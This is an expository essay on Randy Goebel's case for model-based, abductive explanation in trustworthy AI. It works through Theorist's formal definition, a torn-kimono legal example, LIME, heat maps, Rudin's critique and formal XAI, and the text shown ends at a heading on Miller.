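# Randy Goebel on why trustworthy AI needs model-based, abductive explanation

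## What Goebel claims about explanation and trust

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Randy Goebel, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, came to the field from logic. He completed his doctorate at the University of British Columbia in 1985, according to the University of Alberta's *Randy Goebel* page, and became known for theoretical work on hypothetical reasoning and belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new facts contradict them. In the 1980s he, David Poole and Romas Aleliunas built Theorist, a program that constructs explanations for observations. He later co-founded the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and, according to Amii's *Randy Goebel* profile, is principal investigator of the university's XAI laboratory. He also co-founded COLIEE, a yearly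 competition in legal question answering.

In its strong form, Goebel's position is that people can trust an AI system's decisions only if they can question its explanations, and that these explanations should come from explicit models and tested hypotheses. This position has to be pieced together from papers, talk abstracts, slides and interviews dated 2018 to 2026. The talks and quoted remarks are his alone, but most of the papers have several authors, so their wording does not always show what Goebel himself would say.

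### Basic terms

In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, including Goebel as corresponding author, use a stopped dishwasher to show what an explanation is. Someone finds the dishwasher silent mid-cycle and guesses that the power has gone off. This is abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The guess draws on a small explicit model, a representation whose parts a person can read and use to derive consequences. In this model, the dishwasher runs only on electricity and shares a circuit with the kitchen light. Together, the model and hypothesis entail the silence, meaning that the dishwasher must be silent if they are true. They also entail that the light will not work, so the person can test the guess by flicking the switch. "The power is off" is then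 a model-based explanation, and the person who receives it is the explainee.

Suppose instead that a phone app listens to the machine and displays "call a technician". If nobody can readily interpret how the app gets from sound to advice, it is a black box. A second program could feed the app altered recordings and report that the last two seconds of sound mattered most. That would be a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces by probing the system after training. It is faithful if those two seconds did produce the advice, but even then the owner learns nothing about electricity from it.

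Atakishiyev and colleagues also distinguish interpretability from explainability, terms that many papers use interchangeably. They describe interpretability as a static property that lets a person inspect a model and analyse it part by part. Explainability, in their account, is dynamic and concerns the reasons a system gives for a particular output. They prefer to place models on a spectrum of interpretability rather than sort them into interpretable and uninterpretable ones.

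### The argument as five premises

The order of the premises below and the step from them to a conclusion about trust are a reconstruction. The texts support each premise, some more strongly than others.

1. AI systems err in ways that are not obvious. Goebel, Chander and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable AI*, begin with an error anyone can see, an image caption that has a dog "sitting" on a hardwood floor when it is lying half under a bed. The harder cases, they argue, are outputs that are not obviously wrong, and in medicine or law a false positive can be disastrous. They give no figures for how often this happens.

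2. People in medicine and law need reasons as well as answers. The 2018 paper has this almost word for word. Its example is a prediction of prostate cancer, which calls for some explanation or some ordering of the evidence behind it.

3. Those people must be able to question the reasons. Here the "must" is a reconstruction. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that dialogue lets an explainee ask about a prediction and so "build deeper trust", which makes questioning valuable without making it necessary. Goebel comes closer in an interview with Salifou (2023), in *A human interest story*. His laboratory, he explains there, starts from the problem of what extra knowledge a game-playing program would need in order to answer why it made one move rather than another.

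4. Questions about the subject need an explicit model of the subject. Goebel and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "we need explicit modeling and reasoning tools" to explain how and why a system reached a result, and they used the phrase "model-based explanation" for what such tools would produce. The 2020 paper supplies an illustration. From "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", a program derives that Socrates is mortal. One explanation retraces the deduction, which suits someone debugging the program. Another concerns what it means to be a man and to be mortal. If the program announced that Socrates is a duck, a reader would doubt it because of what the sentence means, without ever looking at the mechanism.

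5. Hypotheses tested against that model supply the answers. In an interview that Amii (2019) published, Goebel described his background as formal philosophy and building systems that create hypotheses about data, as scientists do, and added: "In there lies all of the mechanisms you need to do explanation." Atakishiyev and colleagues spell out the procedure. A reasoner notices an observation that accepted hypotheses do not cover, finds a new hypothesis by abduction, deduces its consequences and checks them against existing knowledge, and accepts it once it has survived enough verification. The link between this procedure and the explainee's questions in premise 3 is a reconstruction. The authors treat abduction as the ancestor of scientific and causal explanation in AI; they do not argue that nothing else could answer the questions.

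The word "model" in premise 4 covers both a system's model of its subject and its model of itself. The 2018 complaint about AlphaGo and the poker program DeepStack was that neither had an internal model of its task. In 2023 Goebel told Salifou that systems should represent "their own information, their own knowledge", and by 2026 he was defining XAI as a system's ability to represent itself well enough to explain its predictions. The difference matters because a neural network with an oncology textbook attached could answer many questions about prostate cancer and still leave open why it flagged a particular patient. The undated *Vision and goals of the Amii Explainable AI (xAI) Lab* includes both ideas, that a system must maintain internal models so that it can explain its own performance and that explanations are "NEVER domain independent".

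### From explicit models to causal ones

The 2018 paper, which eight authors wrote to introduce a workshop, already discusses debugging and teaching, themes that Goebel returned to later. The popular remedy for the mislabelled dog is to add more pictures of sitting and lying dogs to the training data. The authors object that this may not correct the problem, and that someone then has to bear the cost of recreating the model. They also write that AlphaGo and DeepStack beat the best human players but have no obvious instructional value. They offer no evidence for the claim about instructional value, but Goebel repeated it when he told Salifou that AlphaGo is "not a teacher, it's a performer".

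*Explain Yourself* (2019), a talk Goebel gave in Dortmund in April and again in June at the Japanese AI society's conference, makes a stricter demand. It says that AI as a science, like every other science, needs "accurate explainable causal models". Goebel also sketches a "semantic stack", a framework for building and understanding systems that can model, predict and explain a domain. A causal model is an explicit model whose links run from causes to effects, so he is asking for more than readable rules. The abstract does not mention trust. It argues that science requires explanation, and that argument does not depend on caring about users' confidence.

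### The five levels of explanation

In their 2020 framework paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues sort explanatory systems by what each offers the explainee. They model the scheme on the levels of driving automation, which run from no automation to full automation.

| Level | What the explainee gets | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explanation, only an output to accept or reject | Most off-the-shelf classifiers |
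| 1 | One type of explanation | A heat map of the pixels that counted towards "cat" |
| 2 | Alternative explanations | The heat map plus an explanation in words |
| 3 | An explanation that fits what the explainee knows | Medical detail for the therapist, lay terms for the patient |
| 4 | A dialogue in which the explainee can keep asking | Richard Feynman and a BBC reporter |

The paper's last illustration is a 1983 interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Feynman why two magnets repel each other when like poles come close. Feynman replied that a proper explanation depended on what the reporter already knew, and that any answer could prompt more questions, with no natural end. The authors conclude that an explainer has to know something about the explainee (Level 3) and be able to keep answering questions (Level 4). They add that evaluations of XAI systems should be based on the explainee's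 satisfaction with such an exchange.

They also caution against reading the levels as grades of quality. The scheme is informal, the vertical axis of their diagram does not imply that any measure exists, and readers should not infer that a system with dialogue is better than one without. This is hard to reconcile with their remark, shortly before, that they expect some evaluation measure to confirm higher-level explanations as "better". But the explicit disclaimer should count for more than that expectation.

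More important for Goebel's argument, none of the levels requires an explicit model of the subject. A heat map that a separate method fits to a black box after training counts as Level 1, just as a readable set of rules could. In 2020, the authors classified four well-known methods as Level 1 and one as Level 2, and knew of no system at Level 3 or 4. Chatbots now routinely take follow-up questions and adjust their vocabulary, so a system can come close to the description of Level 4 without meeting premise 4.

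The journal version, *A Multi-Component Framework for the Analysis and Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Atakishiyev and colleagues, 2021), has eleven authors, two more than the first version. In the published reviews, one referee thought the manuscript was closer to a survey than to an original contribution. The referee asked for more references and examples in the passage on levels, and asked how the analysis relates to the confidence one can place in a model.

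### Debugging foundation models

From 2023 onwards, Goebel puts more emphasis on debugging. He told Salifou that if systems were designed to be explainable, "we would at least be able to debug them". In a February 2025 seminar, he called debugging foundation models the largest "elephant in the room" (Goebel, 2025, *AI Seminar Series 2025*). "Foundation models" usually means large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Goebel extends the term to cover a "neurosymbolic" spectrum from neural networks to logic, with probability and reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in between. He suggests that a coordinated stack of such models could be the basis of a new era of AI.

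In slides for a March 2026 talk, *A (partial) framework for debugging foundation models*, Goebel (2026) holds that there are only three ways to interact with a computer program: ask it a question, give it an input, or ask it to explain an answer. Each kind of model needs its own version of all three. Suppose a logical knowledge base contains A and the rule "if A then B", and someone establishes that B is false. The program has to give up A or the rule, and a person can see which one it gave up. For a system that learned by reinforcement, the explanation of an action has to refer to the rewards it learned from. Neural networks fare worst. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, adjusts the numerical weights that contributed to a wrong output, but in Goebel's view this can only improve later predictions and cannot correct the error.

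The later talks partly conflict with the framework paper on debugging. In a passage headed "Debugging versus explanation", Atakishiyev and colleagues classify information about a network's inner workings as an aid for its developers that falls short of a real explanation for its users. In the later talks, debugging is a main reason for wanting explanations at all. The two positions are compatible if debugging means finding out what a system has got wrong about its subject, as it does in Goebel's opening example. That example is an error by Google's Gemini model involving the Springside Theodore Combines, a baseball team that two small Saskatchewan farming towns formed by combining their players. The word "combine" has many meanings, according to the slides.

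### Required for trust, or a help to it

The most emphatic sentence about trust is in the 2018 paper, where Goebel and colleagues call acceptance and trust "mandatory in safety-critical systems", though they claim only that transparent and explainable systems would increase trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Longo, Goebel and colleagues (2020) name gaining users' trust as one of the principal reasons to produce an explanation, but leave open whether anything else would gain it. Speaking for himself in *At the frontier of AI Application*, Goebel (2020) credited explainable AI with a role in "improving" transparency, trust and robustness. All three sources claim that explanation helps trust. In the 2023 interview Goebel does lay down a rule, not to build AI systems that cannot represent their own knowledge, but the remark about building trust in that article comes from his colleague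 Mi-Young Kim.

Goebel begins to use the language of necessity in his later talks. In the abstract of *Why a blend of neurosymbolic methods are necessary for improving the formalization* (2025), his overall hypothesis is that establishing trust in AI behaviour requires mechanisms for reliable operation, and he kept it almost unchanged in the abstract of his 2026 talk. This makes reliability the requirement, but the 2026 slides add that debugging "must be based on explanatory foundations". Together, these texts suggest that trust needs reliability, reliability needs debugging, and debugging needs explanation. This is the closest the texts come to saying that explanation is "required for trust", and it depends on combining two documents and drawing an inference. The second step can be challenged, since extensive testing might show that a system is reliable without anyone being able to explain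 its outputs. The argument also says little about patients or defendants, who might have no way to question a system that judges them even if its developer has debugged it thoroughly.

The framework paper weakens the strong claim further. It accepts that knowing which input features a model used contributes to trust, and post-hoc methods aim to supply that knowledge. It says in one place that a factually wrong explanation is obviously inappropriate, but in another that an explanation may not have to be factual so long as it satisfies the explainee. If the second remark is right, an unfaithful explanation could win trust, and that trust would not be evidence that the system deserved it. The paper wants evaluations to measure five things: trust, satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance and the ability to correct errors. Its authors knew of no Level 4 system that anyone had tested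 this way.

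## Evidence from formal theory: how abductive explanation works

Theorist, the program Goebel built with David Poole and Romas Aleliunas, gives an exact form to his claim that tested hypotheses should supply explanations. Poole dates its start to 1984, when the three were at the University of Waterloo and wanted something simpler than the existing logics for reasoning with assumptions. They had an interpreter in Prolog, a logic programming language, the morning after Poole claimed it would be easy to write. Their 1987 chapter, *Theorist*, describes how the program keeps facts separate from hypotheses and uses ordinary deduction to build consistent theories from which the observations follow, much as people construct scientific theories.

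### The definition

Poole (1989), in *Explanation and Prediction*, sets the definition out formally. A user supplies a set of facts F and a set H of permitted hypotheses. Given an observation g, an explanation is a set D of instances of hypotheses from H that meets two conditions:

- F ∪ D ⊨ g, meaning that the facts and D together entail the observation.
- F ∪ D is consistent, meaning that the facts and D can all be true at once.

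An instance is a hypothesis with the particulars filled in, so "Anna has a broken leg" is an instance of "X has a broken leg".

Restricting D to H excludes guesses that nobody has permitted. A medical system with no hypothesis about poisoning will never suggest poisoning. The entailment condition excludes hypotheses that are compatible with the observation but do not explain it. For example, a patient with a sore leg may be left-handed, but that does not explain the soreness. The condition also excludes causes that only make the observation likely, unless the user permits a further assumption that makes the entailment hold, such as "this broken leg is sore, as broken legs typically are". The consistency condition excludes hypotheses that contradict the facts. Without it, any such hypothesis would explain every observation, since in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement.

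### A torn kimono

Ken Satoh, who works on AI and law at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, describes a suitable case in NII Today's *Understanding “Juris-Informatics”* (2022). A car is about to hit a woman at the edge of a road. Someone pushes her out of its way, and she falls into a ditch, ruining her best clothes. Under Article 698 of Japan's Civil Code, the rescuer does not owe damages if they pushed her to avoid imminent harm.

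In a simpler variant, a bystander pushes a woman and tears her expensive kimono. Nobody disputes the tear, but they disagree about why he pushed her. H contains two hypotheses, *rescue* (he was saving her from a car) and *shove* (he pushed her in anger). F contains three rules:

- If *rescue*, then *torn*.
- If *shove*, then *torn*.
- If *rescue*, then *car* (a car was approaching).

The observation g is *torn*. Two hypotheses have four subsets, and each is a candidate for D.

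| D | Consistent with F? | Entails *torn*? | Result | After adding "no car" to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Yes | No | Not an explanation | Not an explanation |
| *rescue* | Yes | Yes | Minimal explanation | Inconsistent, so it fails |
| *shove* | Yes | Yes | Minimal explanation | Minimal explanation |
| *rescue* and *shove* | Yes | Yes | Explanation, but not minimal | Inconsistent, so it fails |

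The empty set does not explain the observation, because nothing in F states that anyone pushed her. The two hypotheses together are consistent, since no rule forbids mixed motives, but either one alone explains the observation. An explanation is minimal when no smaller subset of it also explains the observation.

Now the woman objects that there was no car. With "no car" in F, *rescue* leads to a contradiction, because the third rule still yields *car*. The rescue would still entail the tear, but it no longer counts as an explanation. The angry shove is the only explanation left, and the bystander loses his defence under Article 698.

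In this framework, a person questions an explanation by denying something that follows from it. The woman did not have to inspect the program to do this. Under Poole's general procedure, the program responds to a new fact by trying to prove its opposite from the old facts and each explanation, and removes every explanation for which the proof succeeds. It also looks for explanations that the new fact makes possible, and drops any explanations that are no longer minimal. The proof that removes the rescue is short enough to print in full, so the bystander can see exactly why his account failed.

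He can reply by disputing the new fact or by proposing a hypothesis missing from H, such as that he stumbled into her. Poole proves that adding a hypothesis keeps the old explanations and may add new ones, whereas adding a fact can remove explanations. So the stumble gives the court a second explanation to weigh, but it cannot clear the bystander of the angry shove.

### From Peirce to differentiable logic

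Atakishiyev and colleagues trace abduction back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the concept. In their account, Pople described an algorithm for it in 1973 and applied it to medical diagnosis. Theorist extended the idea to full first-order logic, which can express relations among individuals, and to any subject. Muggleton then developed inductive logic programming, and Evans and Grefenstette made it differentiable by giving it a gradient, which measures which changes to a logic program would improve it. The kind of search that trains neural networks can therefore also look for rules.

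The step from Theorist to inductive logic programming is larger than this line suggests. In the kimono case, a person wrote the general rules and the program found a particular cause, whereas inductive logic programming learns the general rules. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two birds, Tweety, which flies, and Pengu, a penguin that does not. From these, the program learns that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and that penguins are abnormal.

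Theorist only selects and combines hypotheses that someone has already written down. The 1987 chapter mentions "a kind of learning" among Theorist's uses, but Poole (1989), in *A methodology for using a default and abductive reasoning system*, states that it is not meant as a learning system and has no way to generate new hypotheses. Goebel's 2019 description of systems that create hypotheses as scientists do fits the later programs better than his own.

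But its definition is still in use. Tudor and colleagues state the same two conditions for s(CASP), a current reasoning program that can turn its proofs into justifications in ordinary language.

In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) read Peirce's abduction as an exploratory activity that extends over time, and they object to treating it as one inference step. They draw on his writings to describe a process in which someone notices a surprising event, generates possible explanations, judges their plausibility, settles on one, and then extends it while leaving it open to refutation. Theorist's definition covers only part of this process. It specifies which combinations of given hypotheses would account for a given observation, but not why a torn kimono needs explaining or how anyone came to think of a rescue. The exchange between the woman and the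 bystander is closer to the process Hoffman and colleagues describe, and there the program is one tool in an inquiry that people conduct. Their reading fits Goebel's interest in dialogue rather well, though it gives formal logic a smaller role.

### Causal models and Pearl's "estimand"

Atakishiyev and colleagues say that causal explanation is perhaps the strictest form, because a causal model gives a recipe for reconstructing a prediction. They argue that abduction and causal reasoning have similar architectures. In both, a reasoner starts from incomplete assumptions, constructs an explanation, and revises it until it answers the query.

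Theorist bears this out in practice. Poole has users write rules from causes to effects. The program reasons back from an observation to possible causes, then forward to their other effects. Poole illustrates this with an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. Rain or a sprinkler can wet the grass, and wet grass is cold and shiny and wets shoes. Someone who observes cold, shiny grass has two possible explanations and can predict wet shoes from either. Someone who observes rain can predict wet grass, but cannot then conclude that the sprinkler was running. Adding rules from effects back to causes would risk that mistaken conclusion.

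However, the causal direction comes from whoever writes the rules. Suppose F also contained the rule "if the insurer's file is accurate, the kimono is torn", and H permitted the hypothesis that the file is accurate. That hypothesis is consistent with F and, together with F, entails the tear, so it meets the definition even though the file did not cause the tear. A court might also well ask whether the kimono would still have torn if nobody had pushed her. The kimono rules cannot settle this, because F leaves the state of the kimono open if both hypotheses are false. When Goebel called in 2019 for accurate causal models, he was therefore asking for more than Theorist's definition guarantees.

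The framework paper goes further and states that "estimand" is Pearl's name for an abductive explanation. On the usual meaning of the word, this is a mistake. In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate, such as the average difference a drug makes to survival. The explanation "the bystander was saving her from a car" is a claim that can be false, and together with F it entails the tear. An estimand such as "the proportion of pushes that tear a kimono" is neither true nor false, and no observation follows from it. The paper describes a formal expression that a reasoner derives from a causal graph to answer a query. This description fits an estimand well enough, but the passage quotes no definition from Pearl that would support equating that expression with the explanation. The broader comparison between abductive and causal reasoning does not depend on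 this claim.

### Cost and choice

A set of n hypotheses has 2ⁿ subsets, which means four for the kimono example, 1,048,576 for 20 hypotheses and more than a billion for 30. Hypotheses with variables can create even more possibilities. In an example Poole adapts, someone fetches a gun, perhaps to go hunting, and there is a separate explanation for every place where they might hunt. Poole avoids this by allowing "hunting somewhere" as a single hypothesis.

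Theorist tries to prove the observation from the facts and hypotheses together and records which hypotheses the proof used, so it doesn't have to list subsets. It then checks consistency by trying to prove each of these hypotheses false from the facts and the hypotheses already accepted. A brain tumour never comes up in a proof about a sore leg, so the program spends no time on it. This saves a great deal of work in ordinary cases but isn't guaranteed to in hard ones. For simple logics like the one in the kimono example, a program can always determine whether an explanation exists. In full first-order logic, the search may never halt. Poole concedes this but says it had caused no trouble in his "albeit limited" experience.

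Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) write in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* that it is impossible to consider every hypothesis about the real world, and that researchers typically assume a set of hypotheses is given and concentrate on evaluating it. Narrowing the context makes the set smaller. For instance, to explain why a regulator of health professionals received a complaint, one need only consider the professionals' conduct or practice. This is sensible, but it may exclude the true explanation, and evaluating the remaining hypotheses cannot recover it.

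More than one explanation may also remain, as both pushes did before the woman mentioned the car, and then the program needs a rule of preference. Minimality is the easiest to defend, because Poole proves that it never discards the only true explanation. He compares explanations by whether one set of assumptions contains another, not by counting assumptions, because it isn't reasonable always to prefer one rare disease to two common ones. Another of his rules favours the explanation that presumes less. If the only observation is a sore leg, "broken leg" is better than "broken tibia", because a broken tibia implies a broken leg and there is no evidence for the extra detail. But Poole grants that the root cause of a problem can be a better explanation than the one that presumes least.

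Neither rule lets us choose between the rescue and the shove, since neither set contains the other and neither hypothesis implies the other. In *On the Comparison of Theories*, Poole (1985) proposed preferring the most specific explanation when answers conflict, and his later systems attach probabilities to assumptions. Probabilities could break the tie, but someone would have to supply and justify them, and the explainee would have to see them. If a program reports an angry shove because shoves are more common than rescues, the bystander needs to know that before he can object.

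Poole's results on preference also matter for dialogue. A program that keeps all the minimal explanations can process observations one at a time and reach the same result as if they had all arrived together. If it keeps only the explanation with the least abnormal assumptions, it can go wrong, because a later observation may favour an explanation it has discarded. A system meant to answer follow-up questions may therefore have to store explanations other than the one it currently prefers, which takes more memory and time.

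### Where the model comes from, and whether it is true

In Theorist, the user supplies both F and H. Poole defines facts as knowledge that one is not prepared to give up for the sake of some argument, and adds that "one person's facts may be another's hypotheses". This matters in a dispute, because whoever enters "no car" as a fact has ruled out the rescue, while a bystander who entered it as a hypothesis could still contest it.

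Writing down enough knowledge is also hard. Satoh points out in NII Today that the text of a legal article is not sufficient, because its meaning depends on unwritten conditions, and that judging what counts as imminent harm takes a degree of common sense. Katsumi Nitta, also interviewed in that issue, says that legal rules fall short on real problems unless there are also rules about the outside world. The Cyc project has spent four decades encoding common sense by hand, and according to Tudor and colleagues it needs more than 1,100 specialised reasoners to use it. Tudor and colleagues propose learning rules from small datasets, with accuracy they describe as comparable to deep learning, and using language models to translate sentences into logic. Both would save labour, but someone still has to check that the learned rule or the translation is right.

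An explanation can meet both of Theorist's conditions and still be false. If the kimono was already torn when the woman left home, neither push explains the tear, even if the derivation is valid. If the woman failed to see the car, the program has rejected the true explanation and kept one that blames her rescuer. Poole treats such errors as bugs in the knowledge base. When nothing in H can explain a patient's symptoms, the builder knows that some assumption is wrong and can look for it. But if a false model explains every symptom, the builder gets no such warning and can find the error only by checking the model against the world. An explicit model offers a modest advantage here, because a judge can find the line "no car" and ask what evidence supports it.

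Even that depends on the judge being able to follow the model. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) echo Goebel's invited talk of that year in arguing that XAI has much to learn from research on automated reasoning. They still maintain that modern reasoning systems are hardly explainable "just by virtue of being symbolic". The first expert systems could list the rules behind a decision, but the list left out the system's general goals and its strategy for solving the problem.

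The kimono rules also explain only the tear. If a neural network had classified the bystander as liable, the rules would not explain why, just as an oncology textbook doesn't explain why a network flagged a patient. To explain the network's output, g would have to be that output and F would have to include a description of the network. Formal XAI researchers compute "abductive explanations" of classifiers in roughly this way.

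## Evidence from conceptual analysis: explicit models or approximations of a black box

The kimono rules could explain a tear, but not why a neural network found the bystander liable. In their framework paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining a mechanism and explaining a meaning. Much of Goebel's case against relying on post-hoc explanation depends on this distinction.

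### Mechanism and meaning

The paper uses the syllogism about Socrates to distinguish two kinds of explanation. It calls an explanation "proof-theoretic" if it retraces the deduction and "semantic" if it concerns what it is to be a man and to be mortal.

In a logical system, the two kinds of explanation overlap more than the paper suggests. If someone had typed "all men are ducks", the program would validly deduce that Socrates is a duck, and anyone who followed its steps would find the false premise in the proof. The steps inside a neural network are arithmetic on long lists of numbers rather than sentences about men or ducks, so an engineer could trace the whole computation and still not know what the network had got wrong about its subject.

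Atakishiyev and colleagues apply the distinction to heat maps, which they regard as superficial "hints" that help with debugging more than they explain. In one of their examples, a network recognises objects in a scene. When it mislabels something, a heat map does little for a lay user but may help a researcher work around the network's limitations. The researchers on that project added a knowledge graph (a store of facts about how things are related) and used it to adjust the network's confidence scores. Atakishiyev and colleagues count this as a good use of semantics to explain an opaque system. The example is slightly odd, because adjusting an output doesn't explain it. The passage on Socrates also gives no procedure for generating a semantic explanation.

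### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It needs no access to a system's internals, and the framework paper calls it the most cited method of that kind.

Suppose a black box decides whether to flag a man for a prostate biopsy. It uses three yes-or-no features: a raised level of PSA (a protein that doctors measure in the blood), an abnormal scan and a family history of the disease. Its users don't know this, but it flags anyone who has a raised PSA and at least one of the other two. It has flagged a patient who has all three. LIME would explain this in four steps:

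1. Perturb the input. LIME creates variants of the patient's record by switching features off. Three features allow only eight records, so this example uses them all. For an image or a long text, LIME would take a random sample.
2. Query the system. It runs the black box on every variant and records a 1 for "flagged" or a 0 for "not flagged".
3. Weight nearby points. Variants that resemble the patient count for more. Here, each changed feature halves the weight.
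4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear formula, to the weighted results.

The objective is to find the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where x is the patient's record, f is the black box, and the sum runs over the variants z. The weight πₓ(z) falls as z gets further from x. The sum measures how badly g imitates f near this patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. If the limit allows all three features, the best formula is 0.89 × PSA + 0.22 × scan + 0.22 × family history − 0.30.

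| Raised PSA | Abnormal scan | Family history | Weight | Black box | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.25 | 0 | 0.59 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0 | −0.07 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | −0.07 |
| No | No | No | 0.125 | 0 | −0.30 |

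The formula is close for the patient himself and reasonably ranks PSA first. It does worst on the man with only a raised PSA. It gives him 0.59, which is closer to a flag than to no flag, but the black box does not flag him. A sum of separate contributions cannot express the condition "at least one of the other two".

The patient can use the formula to find out which features counted most and what the result would be if his scan had been normal, but not why a raised PSA suggests cancer. He also cannot object as the woman in the kimono case did, by denying something that follows from the explanation. He might correctly point out that a harmless enlargement of the prostate also raises PSA, but this does not contradict or change the formula. LIME's formula is an explicit model, since anyone can read it and work out its consequences, but it describes how the black box behaves for cases similar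 to this patient's and does not describe the prostate.

If the limit allows only one feature, LIME gives "raised PSA", which is equally true of the man the black box did not flag. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, illustrate this fault with two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank approves Bessie and turns down Clive, but its AI system gives the same age range and income range as the explanation for both decisions. The paper reports that such clashes occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models. That figure is a worst case, but applicants might actually receive explanations like these.

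### The laboratory's own heat maps

Goebel's laboratory has itself built post-hoc methods. In *An Introduction to Deep Visual Explanation*, Babiker and Goebel (2017) separate the coarse and fine patterns in a trained image classifier's internal activations, then recombine them into a map of the pixels that mattered. They present the method as a debugging aid, on a spectrum that runs from inserting print statements in a program to inferring explanatory hypotheses by abduction. When they blurred a picture of a traffic light enough, the classifier got it wrong, but the map still highlighted the right region. They concluded that the classifier relied on specific pixel values, which is useful for a developer to know. They also applied the method to a classifier of skin lesions, where the map highlighted the lesion. A dermatologist would learn little from that, because the lesion is the relevant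 region whether the verdict is benign or malignant.

*Using KL-divergence to focus Deep Visual Explanation* (2017) presents Babiker and Goebel's second method. It measures how far the classifier's scores are from the correct label, and uses the gradient of that difference to weight the internal activations. Because it needs the correct label as an input, a developer can use it on labelled test images, but a doctor can't use it on a new patient. Babiker and Goebel compared two networks and found that the more accurate one produced smaller highlighted areas, which they took as better visualisations, although a small area can still be the wrong one. In both papers they judged the maps by looking at examples and did not check whether removing the highlighted pixels changed the output.

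Goebel and colleagues reproduced the second method's maps as a "visual explanation" in the same 2018 paper that called for explicit models. The framework paper is inconsistent about this work. It says that adding a module like the laboratory's makes a neural network explainable, but later gives the same work as an example of explaining mechanism. Its proposed architecture pairs an "explainable model" with an interface, such as a dialogue manager, and the explainable model may use post-hoc methods. The paper does say that identifying the features behind a prediction is not enough for everything XAI researchers want, including a conversation about whether to use the system at all. This makes post-hoc explanation insufficient, whereas the strong version of Goebel's position would rule it out.

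### Rudin: replace the black box

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws the more radical conclusion that nobody needs an imitation of a black box if a readable model can do the same task. Her 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* argues that an explanation which matched a black box everywhere would be equivalent to it. Any simpler imitation must therefore be wrong somewhere, as LIME's formula is wrong about the man with only a raised PSA.

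This depends on whether readable models are accurate enough. In 2017, Babiker and Goebel accepted a trade-off, writing that methods like Bayesian networks (graphs of probabilistic dependencies) are easier to interpret "but less accurate". Three years later, in the framework paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues, including Babiker and Goebel, called the trade-off "specious" and cited Rudin. They argued that deep learning can lose its advantage when labelled data are scarce or training costs too much, and that nothing in principle makes decision trees less accurate. They also pointed out that strips of tape on a speed limit sign made a Tesla read it as 85 mph, so high accuracy on a standard dataset may not carry over to the road.

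These arguments show that accuracy and readability need not conflict, but they don't show that a readable model will be as accurate as a neural network on a particular task. To find that out, someone has to build both and compare them. That is reasonable to try with a table of clinical features. For photographs, a decision tree over individual pixels would probably be inaccurate, and no one could make much sense of it.

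Even a readable model can include irrelevant conditions in its explanations. Suppose a hospital replaces its black box with a decision tree that makes the same decisions but checks family history first. If a man has a raised PSA, an abnormal scan and no family history, his path through the tree includes all three conditions. The tree would therefore list the absence of a risk factor among the reasons for flagging him, although he would have been flagged with or without a family history. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that in experiments, often more than 80% of a tree's paths contained redundant conditions of this kind.

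Goebel would probably agree with Rudin about readability but object that readability is not enough. The tree contains the rule that a raised PSA and an abnormal scan lead to a biopsy, but not the reason for that rule. A patient who asks about harmless enlargement learns no more from the tree than he did from LIME.

### Formal XAI: a guarantee about the classifier

Formal XAI keeps the classifier, whatever it is, and replaces approximation with proof. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev start with a classifier κ that has given the output c to an input v. An abductive explanation is a minimal set X of features such that

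for every possible input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

If the features in X keep their actual values, the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. X is minimal if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee.

The procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. For the patient with all three biopsy features, it first tries to drop PSA. A man with a normal PSA, an abnormal scan and a family history would not be flagged, so the procedure keeps PSA. It then tries to drop the scan. Anyone with a raised PSA and a family history is flagged whatever the scan shows, so the procedure drops the scan. It keeps family history, since a raised PSA alone is not enough for a flag. The result is "raised PSA and family history". If the procedure had tried to drop family history before the scan, it would have returned "raised PSA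 and abnormal scan", which is equally valid.

Abductive explanation is the best answer to the bank's mistake. Bessie and Clive could never receive the same abductive explanation for opposite decisions, because the values they share would guarantee the same output for both. Such an explanation also avoids Rudin's objection, because its claim is exactly correct and doesn't cover the classifier's behavior everywhere.

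This guarantee requires someone to translate the classifier into logic and an automated reasoner to check each attempt to drop a feature. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev admit that the early results on larger classifiers were not encouraging, though researchers have since found efficient methods for several families of classifier. The definition also covers every possible input, including combinations that never occur in real patients, so an explanation may contain features that make no practical difference.

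"Abductive" has a narrower meaning in formal XAI than it did in Theorist. The two definitions share the entailment condition, but Theorist's hypotheses are guesses about the world that may be false. In formal XAI, the patient's PSA and family history are already known, and the procedure only selects which of these facts were sufficient for the output. If a classifier had learned to flag anyone scanned on a certain brand of machine, the brand would be a valid abductive explanation. A developer would find this useful, but the patient would learn only about the classifier, not about his prostate.

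### Miller: explanation as an answer to someone

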